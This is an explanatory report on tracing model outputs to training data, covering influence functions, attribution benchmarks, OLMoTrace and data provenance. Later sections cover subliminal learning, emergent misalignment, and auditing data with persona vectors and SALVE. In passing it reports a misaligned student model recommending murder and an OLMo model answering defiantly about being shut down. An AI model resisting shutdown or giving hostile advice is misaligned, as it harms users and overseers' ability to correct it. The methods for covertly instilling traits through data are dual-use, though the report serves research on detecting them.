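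Influence functions are harder to apply to neural networks. The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and neither is usually true of a network. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters would need a billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by computing only its product with a gradient. Their estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The correlation with retraining was still 0.86 for a neural network that had not finished training, though it had only 2,616 parameters.

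### Four children in a hospital dataset

Koh and Liang also tested whether influence could reveal a fault that the model's weights would not show. They trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test set.

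The cause would have been easy to miss in the model's weights, because 14 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. The influence scores for one misjudged child made the cause obvious. Each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, and the three who had returned to hospital were the ones making the prediction worse.

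Here attribution traced one wrong prediction to a fault in the data. It could not identify the 20 children whose records had been deleted, because only records in the training data have influence scores. Koh and Liang knew about those children because they had deleted the records themselves. A hospital's own developer would see four children among 20,000 patients and would still have to ask what had happened to the rest. Dana's investigator would have the same problem with the self-employed people the bank turned away.

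### Comparing predictions with retrained models

The usual measure of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, which *TRAK* (2023) introduced along with a faster method of the same name. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example by dropping a different 1% each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on a test example.
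3. Use the attribution method to predict those losses, normally by adding up the scores of individual training examples.
4. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and real losses, then average it over many test examples.

A score of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than guessing. If it ranked four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true order was 1, 3, 2, 4, the score would be 1 − 6 × (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

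Only the order of the predictions counts, so a method can do well even if their sizes are wrong. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two established methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, before plotting them beside the real losses. Adding up scores also assumes that examples act separately. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a counterexample with four groups of data. The output depends on having at least one of the first two groups and at least one of the last two, a rule that no sum of individual scores can reproduce.

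Chance in training lowers the score as well. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe the effect with a formula for ordinary correlation, which differed little from rank correlation in their tests:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the ratio of the variance due to chance to the variance due to the choice of data, and R is the number of retrainings averaged for each subset. For a typical image in one of Vary and colleagues' tests, λ was 3.43, so even perfect predictions would score only about 0.48 against single retrainings and 0.77 against averages of five. By estimating λ and allowing for it, they reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

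### Accuracy and cost on larger models

MAGIC is the most accurate method, but also one of the most computationally intensive. It fixes every random choice in training, then works backwards through each training step to calculate the influence exactly. With 1% of the data dropped, it scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for older methods. On a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC because the older methods estimate the average effect over many training runs, although someone asking why a particular model gave an answer wants to know about the one run that produced it.

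MAGIC needs three to five times as much computing to explain each output as it took to train the model. For a model that took three months to train, explaining one answer on the same machines would take nine to 15 months. The scores also fall as researchers drop more of the data, up to 20%. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computing needed to explain many outputs by measuring well-chosen combinations of them, so that each backward pass provides information about several outputs. Its largest test was on a language model with 92 million parameters.

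Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, is harder to trace than fine-tuning. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) divides the data into overlapping groups and learns small adjustments to a model's internal activity that imitate extra training on each group. It then measures how the adjustments change the model's loss on a test text and looks for a small number of training examples that could account for all the changes. The table compares STRIDE with AirRep, which uses learned representations of the texts; LoGRA, which uses gradients; and TF-IDF, which matches words.

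| Method | Score, 897 million parameters | Hours, 1.38 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.160 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.144 | 116.1 |
| LoGRA | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| TF-IDF | 0.086 | 8.3 |

Dagli and colleagues extrapolated the times for AirRep and LoGRA from partial runs. STRIDE is an improvement, but 0.16 is a weak correlation, and these models are small by current standards. Chance in training may explain some of the shortfall. Still, a company could not responsibly use scores this weak to tell an author that her book had caused a particular sentence.

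Influence functions are also harder to use on larger models because, as *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out, each example's gradient is as large as the model itself. At two bytes per number, the gradient for one document in a 1.4-billion-parameter model takes 2.8 gigabytes, so storing a million of them would take 2.8 petabytes. Compressing the gradients makes it possible to work with larger models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) covers models with up to 32 billion parameters, though only for their fine-tuning data. Checking such estimates takes a lot of computation even in research on grammar. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports about 5,700 hours of GPU time for validation by retraining.

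### Influential examples that don't state the fact

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most influential training examples for a fact mention both names in it, such as Warsaw and Poland in "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". They trained one small language model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts, then looked at facts that only the first model knew. Of the ten sentences that one influence method ranked highest for each fact, only 19% mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments, such as a city and a date, which the method ranked highly because its adjustment for length gives very short texts extra weight.

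The scores could still be right. A model that has often read "Warsaw" may be more inclined to answer "Warsaw" to any question about a capital, so sentences with only one of the names could have had a real effect. Deleting the supporting sentences also had surprisingly little effect overall, lowering the share of facts the model got right from 20.5% to 17.3%. To find out whether the top-ranked sentences mattered, Sindlinger and colleagues would have had to retrain the model without them. The methods did better with some grammatical patterns. For one type of sentence beginning with "there", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the gap between influential passages and passages that state the fact narrows as models get larger.

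It is easier to identify which documents taught a model a fact if the fact is invented, because the model could not have learned it in earlier training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on such facts, including the output of a made-up function, in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. When one document taught each fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents taught each fact, it found fewer than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the question reduced that share almost to zero. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, did well throughout because each made-up function had a distinctive name.

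Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. The usual language-model loss multiplies each token's gradient by (1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. If training has raised p to 99%, the token's gradient is 1% of what it would be without this factor. The tokens that state the fact then contribute almost nothing, and averaging over the document dilutes their contribution further. When Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset.

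Finding every source of a fact is a slightly different goal from predicting the effect of deleting one source. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them probably changes very little. A low score for each document may therefore be correct as a leave-one-out estimate, but it is little help to someone who wants to know where the model got the fact.

### How OLMoTrace searches the training data

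OLMoTrace avoids estimating influence altogether and looks for text that the output shares with the training data. It comes from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its OLMo language models along with the data they trained on. For the largest model the tool covered at its release, that meant 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

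1. Find every stretch of the model's answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeping only the longest version of each. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The program multiplies together how common each token is, so long stretches with rare words come out on top. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. Fetch up to ten documents containing each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
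4. Merge stretches that overlap, and combine extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25 by how well they match the whole conversation, and highlight the most relevant ones in stronger colours.

The first step uses an index, because reading through all the training data for each answer would be far too slow. Ai2 built the index by sorting every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. To look up part of an answer, the program finds where it would belong in this order, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. The entries on either side share the longest opening with it, so the program needs only one lookup for each starting point in the answer. In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

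OLMoTrace's results are easy to inspect. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data. Users could often follow a link to the original web page. In a Tolkien-style story, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matched a piece of hobbit fan fiction.

### A match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the output or as evidence for its claims. This warning is in some tension with their suggestion to use the tool for fact checking. A false claim copied from an unreliable website would match as well as a true one, so users still have to judge the source.

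An OLMoTrace match shows that certain words were in the training data, but the model might have produced them without that document, because it had seen them elsewhere or because they were the obvious thing to write. In one example from the OLMoTrace paper, a model answered a competition problem using a calculation that came to 210, and the same line appeared in its training data. The model may have memorised the line, but a model that had learned to do such calculations would also have written it. Testing it on similar calculations that are absent from the data would help to distinguish memorisation from learned skill.

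OLMoTrace can also miss a document that affected an output, because a model could paraphrase a passage, translate it or learn a general pattern from it without repeating a long phrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to find the source of a piece of code whose variables had been renamed, because every new name interrupted the match.

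Dagli and colleagues measured the difference between finding copied text and finding text that affected the model. They planted benchmark maths problems in the training data of small models, which memorised some of them. AirRep found the planted copies of 89.8% of the memorised problems and 94.2% of the others, so it was evidently detecting the text whether or not the text had affected the model. LoGRA found 62.1% of the copies, or 74.2% when combined with STRIDE. These lower figures are not necessarily a weakness, because a method that measures effects should miss copies that had no effect.

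Influence scores can also lead people to invent explanations. An OLMo model gave a defiant answer when asked to complete a sentence about humans trying to shut it down. The training example that STRIDE ranked as most influential was a page of advice to American contractors about a government shutdown. Perhaps the model learned something from contractors who keep working until they receive a written order to stop, or perhaps the page ranked highly just because it contained the word "shutdown". Retraining the seven-billion-parameter model without that page to find out would be expensive.

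Sometimes a match is enough, for instance when a novelist wants to know whether her book was in the training data. But OLMoTrace can only search data that its operator has, so she could use it to check the OLMo models but not GPT-6 Astra.

### From a prediction back to the raw records

Finding an influential example still leaves open how it got into its final form. Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025), in *From XAI to XEE*, propose "eXplainable End-to-End" explanations, which join influence to data provenance. Software first finds the training records that most influenced a prediction, then retrieves the history of each one:

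XEE(x) = the provenance of every record that influenced the model's output for x

A demonstration of the tool PROLIT uses the Titanic's passenger list and a small neural network that predicts who survived. A preparation script drops columns such as the passengers' names, fills in missing ages with the median and converts categories such as sex into numbers. As the script runs, PROLIT records what each operation changed and saves the record as a graph. It uses a language model to divide the script into steps and to describe the recorded changes in ordinary language.

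The researchers asked about passenger 436, a 14-year-old girl who survived. TracIn, a method that estimates influence from gradients saved during training, returned three other survivors. The top one was a girl whose age was missing from the raw data, so the script had filled it in. Her provenance record showed this, but an influence score alone would not have. If her age made her influential, the explanation rested partly on a filled-in value.

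The demonstration has gaps. The published diagram gives the filled-in median age as five, which can't be right because half the passengers with known ages would then be five or younger. Missier and colleagues did not check whether the three records influenced the prediction, and could only speculate that the passengers resembled passenger 436 in age or sex. They also did not test the idea with users.

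Even so, combining attribution with provenance could help in Dana's case. Suppose attribution identified the ten past borrowers whose records most lowered her score, and provenance led back to their original paperwork. An investigator who found a payslip in every file might wonder whether the data left out self-employed borrowers. PROLIT's graph wouldn't prompt that question, because it starts from the records the bank has.

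### What developers want from attribution

Dana would probably not be the main user of such a tool. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* reports on interviews held between June and September 2023 with ten practitioners in fields such as healthcare, recruitment and self-driving vehicles. None of them had heard of training data attribution. Those who only used AI systems generally had little interest in the training data or no time to examine it. The developers were more interested, because they spent much of their time fixing data and often blamed it for a model's mistakes.

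In 2024 the researchers surveyed 31 people with experience of developing models. Each saw a mistake by a bird classifier and another by a credit-scoring model, then customised a mock tool to show the training examples that would best explain each mistake. In 39 of the 61 recorded choices, people asked for ten examples, the most the tool allowed, and nobody asked for just one. So nobody chose the combination that research usually studies, which is how removing one training example changes the loss on one test example.

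Participants also disagreed about what the tool should simulate. About 38% of the choices were to remove examples, 39% to give them more weight and 23% to change their labels. People often chose according to the problem they suspected, such as changing a label they thought was wrong or adding data when they thought it lacked variety. They also wanted to know whether fixing one error would damage the model elsewhere, which an influence score for a single prediction doesn't show.

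The survey recorded people's preferences in an unfamiliar interface, and some chose the setting that improved the model most. It did not test whether training-data attribution helped anyone find a fault faster than SHAP scores or a chart of the data. One interviewee suggested combining it with feature attribution. For the credit-scoring mistake, that would show a developer which of the applicant's details influenced the output and which past borrowers the model had learned that from.

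## Training data that look harmless but change the model: subliminal learning

Tracing an output to the right training example helps only if someone can see why the example mattered. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) study a case in which even a correct trace would leave the link unclear. A language model trained on lists of numbers can acquire a favourite animal, though a person who reads the lists will find only numbers. The researchers have every training example and know where it came from, whereas Dana's bank had no records of the self-employed and the pneumonia records left out treatment.

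### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, under the name subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the steps of the experiment:

1. Give one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling it that it loves a certain animal.
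2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the system prompt. Then ask it for its favourite animal.

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that students trained on numbers from a teacher that favored owls chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. Training on numbers was therefore not enough to produce the preference.

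The headline comes from a version of the experiment in which the teacher was misaligned, meaning that it tended to give harmful or hostile answers. The researchers removed the overt signs of this from its data, but one student trained on that data still recommended murder to a user who had complained about her husband. Quotations like this show that such answers are possible, but not how common they are.

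Cloud and colleagues also checked whether the numbers contained a clue that their filter had missed. Hadley and Gultepe report that other language models could not identify the trait from the data. Putting the data in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, did not reveal it either. Shuffling the numbers across the replies removed most of the effect, although every number was still there. Most importantly, the preference did not pass between models that started training from different random weights.

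### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and a small amount of training then changes the teacher. If the student takes a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step cannot move the student further from the teacher overall and will usually move it closer.

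An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. It produces a number score, a + b, and an owl score, 2a, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 1, which also raises its number score to 1. The student starts with both weights at zero and trains only to match the teacher's number score. Raising either weight increases that score equally, so a small training step raises both to 0.1. This also raises the student's owl score from 0 to 0.2, although nobody trained it on owls.

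The general argument is short if the student minimises its squared error. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights and g the gradient of one output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·Δ, and a step of size η changes the student's weights by:

η(g·Δ)g

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is η(g·Δ)², which can't be negative. In the example it is 0.1.

A model with different starting weights would generally connect numbers and owls differently. If the student's owl score had been 2(b − a), the same step would have left that score at zero.

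The theorem doesn't explain the 60%. It concerns small training steps, while real students take many. It also covers only teachers that acquired a trait through training, and the owl teacher just had a system prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for prompted teachers. The researchers found that the system prompt acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations (the values it computes while processing text). Training on the numbers the teacher wrote gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote those numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

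This account also predicts which animal preferences transfer. Across 16 animals, the size of a vector's effect on an untrained Qwen model's answers correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the matching student acquired the preference. For four animals, the vector had no effect on the answers and the preference did not transfer.

### Replications and limits

Other teams have reproduced the effect many times, but its size varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers that preferred the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, while students of teachers that preferred owls named owls only 9% of the time. Skills can also pass from teacher to student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on answers to unrelated questions from a model that was good at counting letters.

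Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The effect weakened or disappeared when the correction was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the student had the same prompt in training and testing, but only to 12.9% when the prompt was removed for testing. Someone who checked the student without its training prompt could easily have concluded that the data were harmless.

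In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that neither LoRA nor shared starting weights are strictly necessary for subliminal learning. They used Pythia, a family of small models, and counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column of the table below gives the median rise among those students.

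| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

So a shared starting model matters greatly for Pythia, but transfer also occurs between different models. The pattern was less clear for OLMo, where sharing the pretraining text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability, so those results may overstate how much transfer would occur in practice.

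Tang and colleagues also made artificial lists that copied only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. This seems to conflict with Cloud and colleagues' shuffling result, but that came from a larger model, and in OLMo the artificial lists kept only 5% to 36%. For a model like Pythia, a counting tool such as those Elazar and colleagues built for web datasets could detect much of the signal, provided the auditor had a neutral model's numbers for comparison, but the auditor still wouldn't know that the unusual counts meant "elephant".

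The counts may not even have a fixed meaning. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers, with no teacher model. They could change a model's favourite animal by choosing which numbers it learned from. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those built by the same recipe with different random seeds. Nobody could therefore predict from the numbers alone which animal a model would favour after training on them.

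Provenance is more useful, and the most valuable entry in a datasheet for the owl numbers would be the name of the model that generated them and its system prompt. On the EU's form, OpenAI named three earlier models that had generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. To judge the risk of subliminal learning, a reader would also want to know whether GPT-6 Astra started from the same weights as any of them.

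A full history would have to cover the teacher's training data as well as the student's. Tang and colleagues trained some teacher models on documents that expressed a preference for bears. When they moved those statements from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers were about equally biased, but much less of the bias reached their students.

### Bad advice with broad effects

In subliminal learning, nobody can see anything wrong with the data. Betley and colleagues found a different problem, emergent misalignment, in 2025. As Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Influence*, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or poor medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Anyone who read the examples could have seen that the code was insecure, but not that a model trained on it might give malicious answers to ordinary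 questions.

Knowing which training examples are bad doesn't show how much each one affects the model. Kowal and colleagues trained a model on a dataset in which half the examples contained insecure code, and it scored only about 1 for "evil" answers on a scale of 0 to 100. When they trained it on just the examples that an attribution method had ranked most influential, the score was roughly ten times as high.

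The effect of training data also depends on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code using different methods. Training with LoRA moved the model's activations towards a pattern associated with a misaligned character, while training all the weights did not.

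Researchers have had some success in predicting how far the bad behaviour will spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a model shows a trained persona on its training topic is often a good guide to the rate on other topics. Limiting the training to a model's earlier layers made an unsafe persona spread more. Both predictions require measurements on a model, and the second requires training it first.

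### Scoring data with persona vectors

If the effect of data depends on the model, one response is to use the model to examine the data. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to do this in their 2025 paper on persona vectors. To get a vector for a trait such as "evil", they take the model's average activations on answers that show the trait and subtract its average activations on answers that don't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that software can compute the vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait.

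The vector can then score a training example before any training takes place. For a question x with the training answer y, the model first writes its own answer, y′. The score, called the projection difference, is:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector and a stands for the model's activations. Suppose a training answer measures 3.0 in the "evil" direction and the model's own answer measures 0.5. The score is 2.5, a warning that training on this example would push the model towards the trait. Another training answer might also measure 3.0 because the question asks for a villain's speech. If the model would already have written a speech that measures 2.8, the score is only 0.2, since there is little left for it to learn. A filter that looked only at the text might reject both.

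Kowal and colleagues tested this score by removing the examples it ranked highest and retraining the model. The score worked well, and better than influence functions, when the bad examples resembled the test questions, as with medical advice or offensive opinions. It was less reliable than influence functions on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, which are much less directly linked to an "evil" character. It scored 1,000 examples in 142 seconds, about eight times faster than influence functions. The team's own method, Concept Influence, combines a persona vector with influence functions. It did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets but took as long to run.

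A still simpler version, which leaves out the model's own answer, did best on a real collection of chatbot conversations. Training on the whole collection raised a model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. This is strong evidence that rating training data in this way can be useful, though all the "evil" scores were low.

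To use persona vectors on the owl numbers, someone has to think of owls first, and even then the vectors might miss the signal. Hadley and Gultepe found no correlation between an untrained model's activations on subliminal data and the teacher's bias. The model's gradients did correlate with the bias, at least when the researchers had used a steering vector to create it.

### What human feedback rewards

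Developers also train chatbots on preference data, in which people compare two answers and choose the better one. Each choice is easy to read, but what hundreds of thousands of them reward in total is not. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe such datasets automatically:

1. A language model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
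2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four of them for each pair.
3. Another language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what the answers differ in, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if it matches the feature on new pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, allowing for its length.

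The method showed that users of LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, strongly disliked refusals. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, though the refusals that lost were often appropriate. In another dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points. The annotators were mostly on the political centre or left, and the examples suggested that they disliked the subject because it was irrelevant to their questions. A model might still learn to avoid sustainability where it was relevant.

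On average, the features captured about two-thirds of what a reward model (a network trained to imitate people's choices) could predict about those choices. They also matched 60% of the reasons annotators wrote down, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features that were not active in the pair.

Movva and colleagues then tested whether one of these descriptions could predict a model's behaviour. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes picked the safe answer on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. After they reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the reward model picked the safe answer 46.2% of the time and did about as well as before on other subjects. The description had therefore identified a cause of the reward model's errors. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward model, so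 the effect on a chatbot's answers is less certain.

This description of the votes stays the same whichever model someone later trains on them, unlike a persona vector score. It therefore suits a datasheet better, but it can't show how the same votes would affect two models differently. It is also unlikely to help with the owl numbers, since it describes differences in meaning.

### Naming the hidden animal

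*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method that can often identify a hidden trait, such as a preference for owls, even if nobody suspected it. When a teacher model generates numbers under a system prompt, those numbers are, on average, most probable under that same prompt. SALVE therefore searches for a system prompt that would make the original model likely to write the dataset. It first finds a set of numerical values that works as a prompt, then asks the model to put those values into words, and keeps the sentences that fit the data best.

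The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A language model that proposed prompts from examples of the data never named it, even with feedback on how well each prompt fitted. SALVE was less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector.

Earlier research showed that ordinary-looking preference data can also pass on traits such as flattery, even to unrelated models. For most of the five models Hu and colleagues tried, SALVE produced at least one prompt that revealed the trait in such data. However, the prompts need careful reading because they can include seemingly unrelated text, such as a warning about carbohydrates after a promise to say nothing negative about people.

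SALVE also identified the animal in numbers from Llama models, although Llama students trained on those numbers in the usual way barely changed. An auditor relying on SALVE would therefore have flagged data that seemed to have no effect. But the Llama students did acquire the preference from the same numbers when Hu and colleagues trained them differently, for example by adjusting only the part of the model that represents individual tokens.
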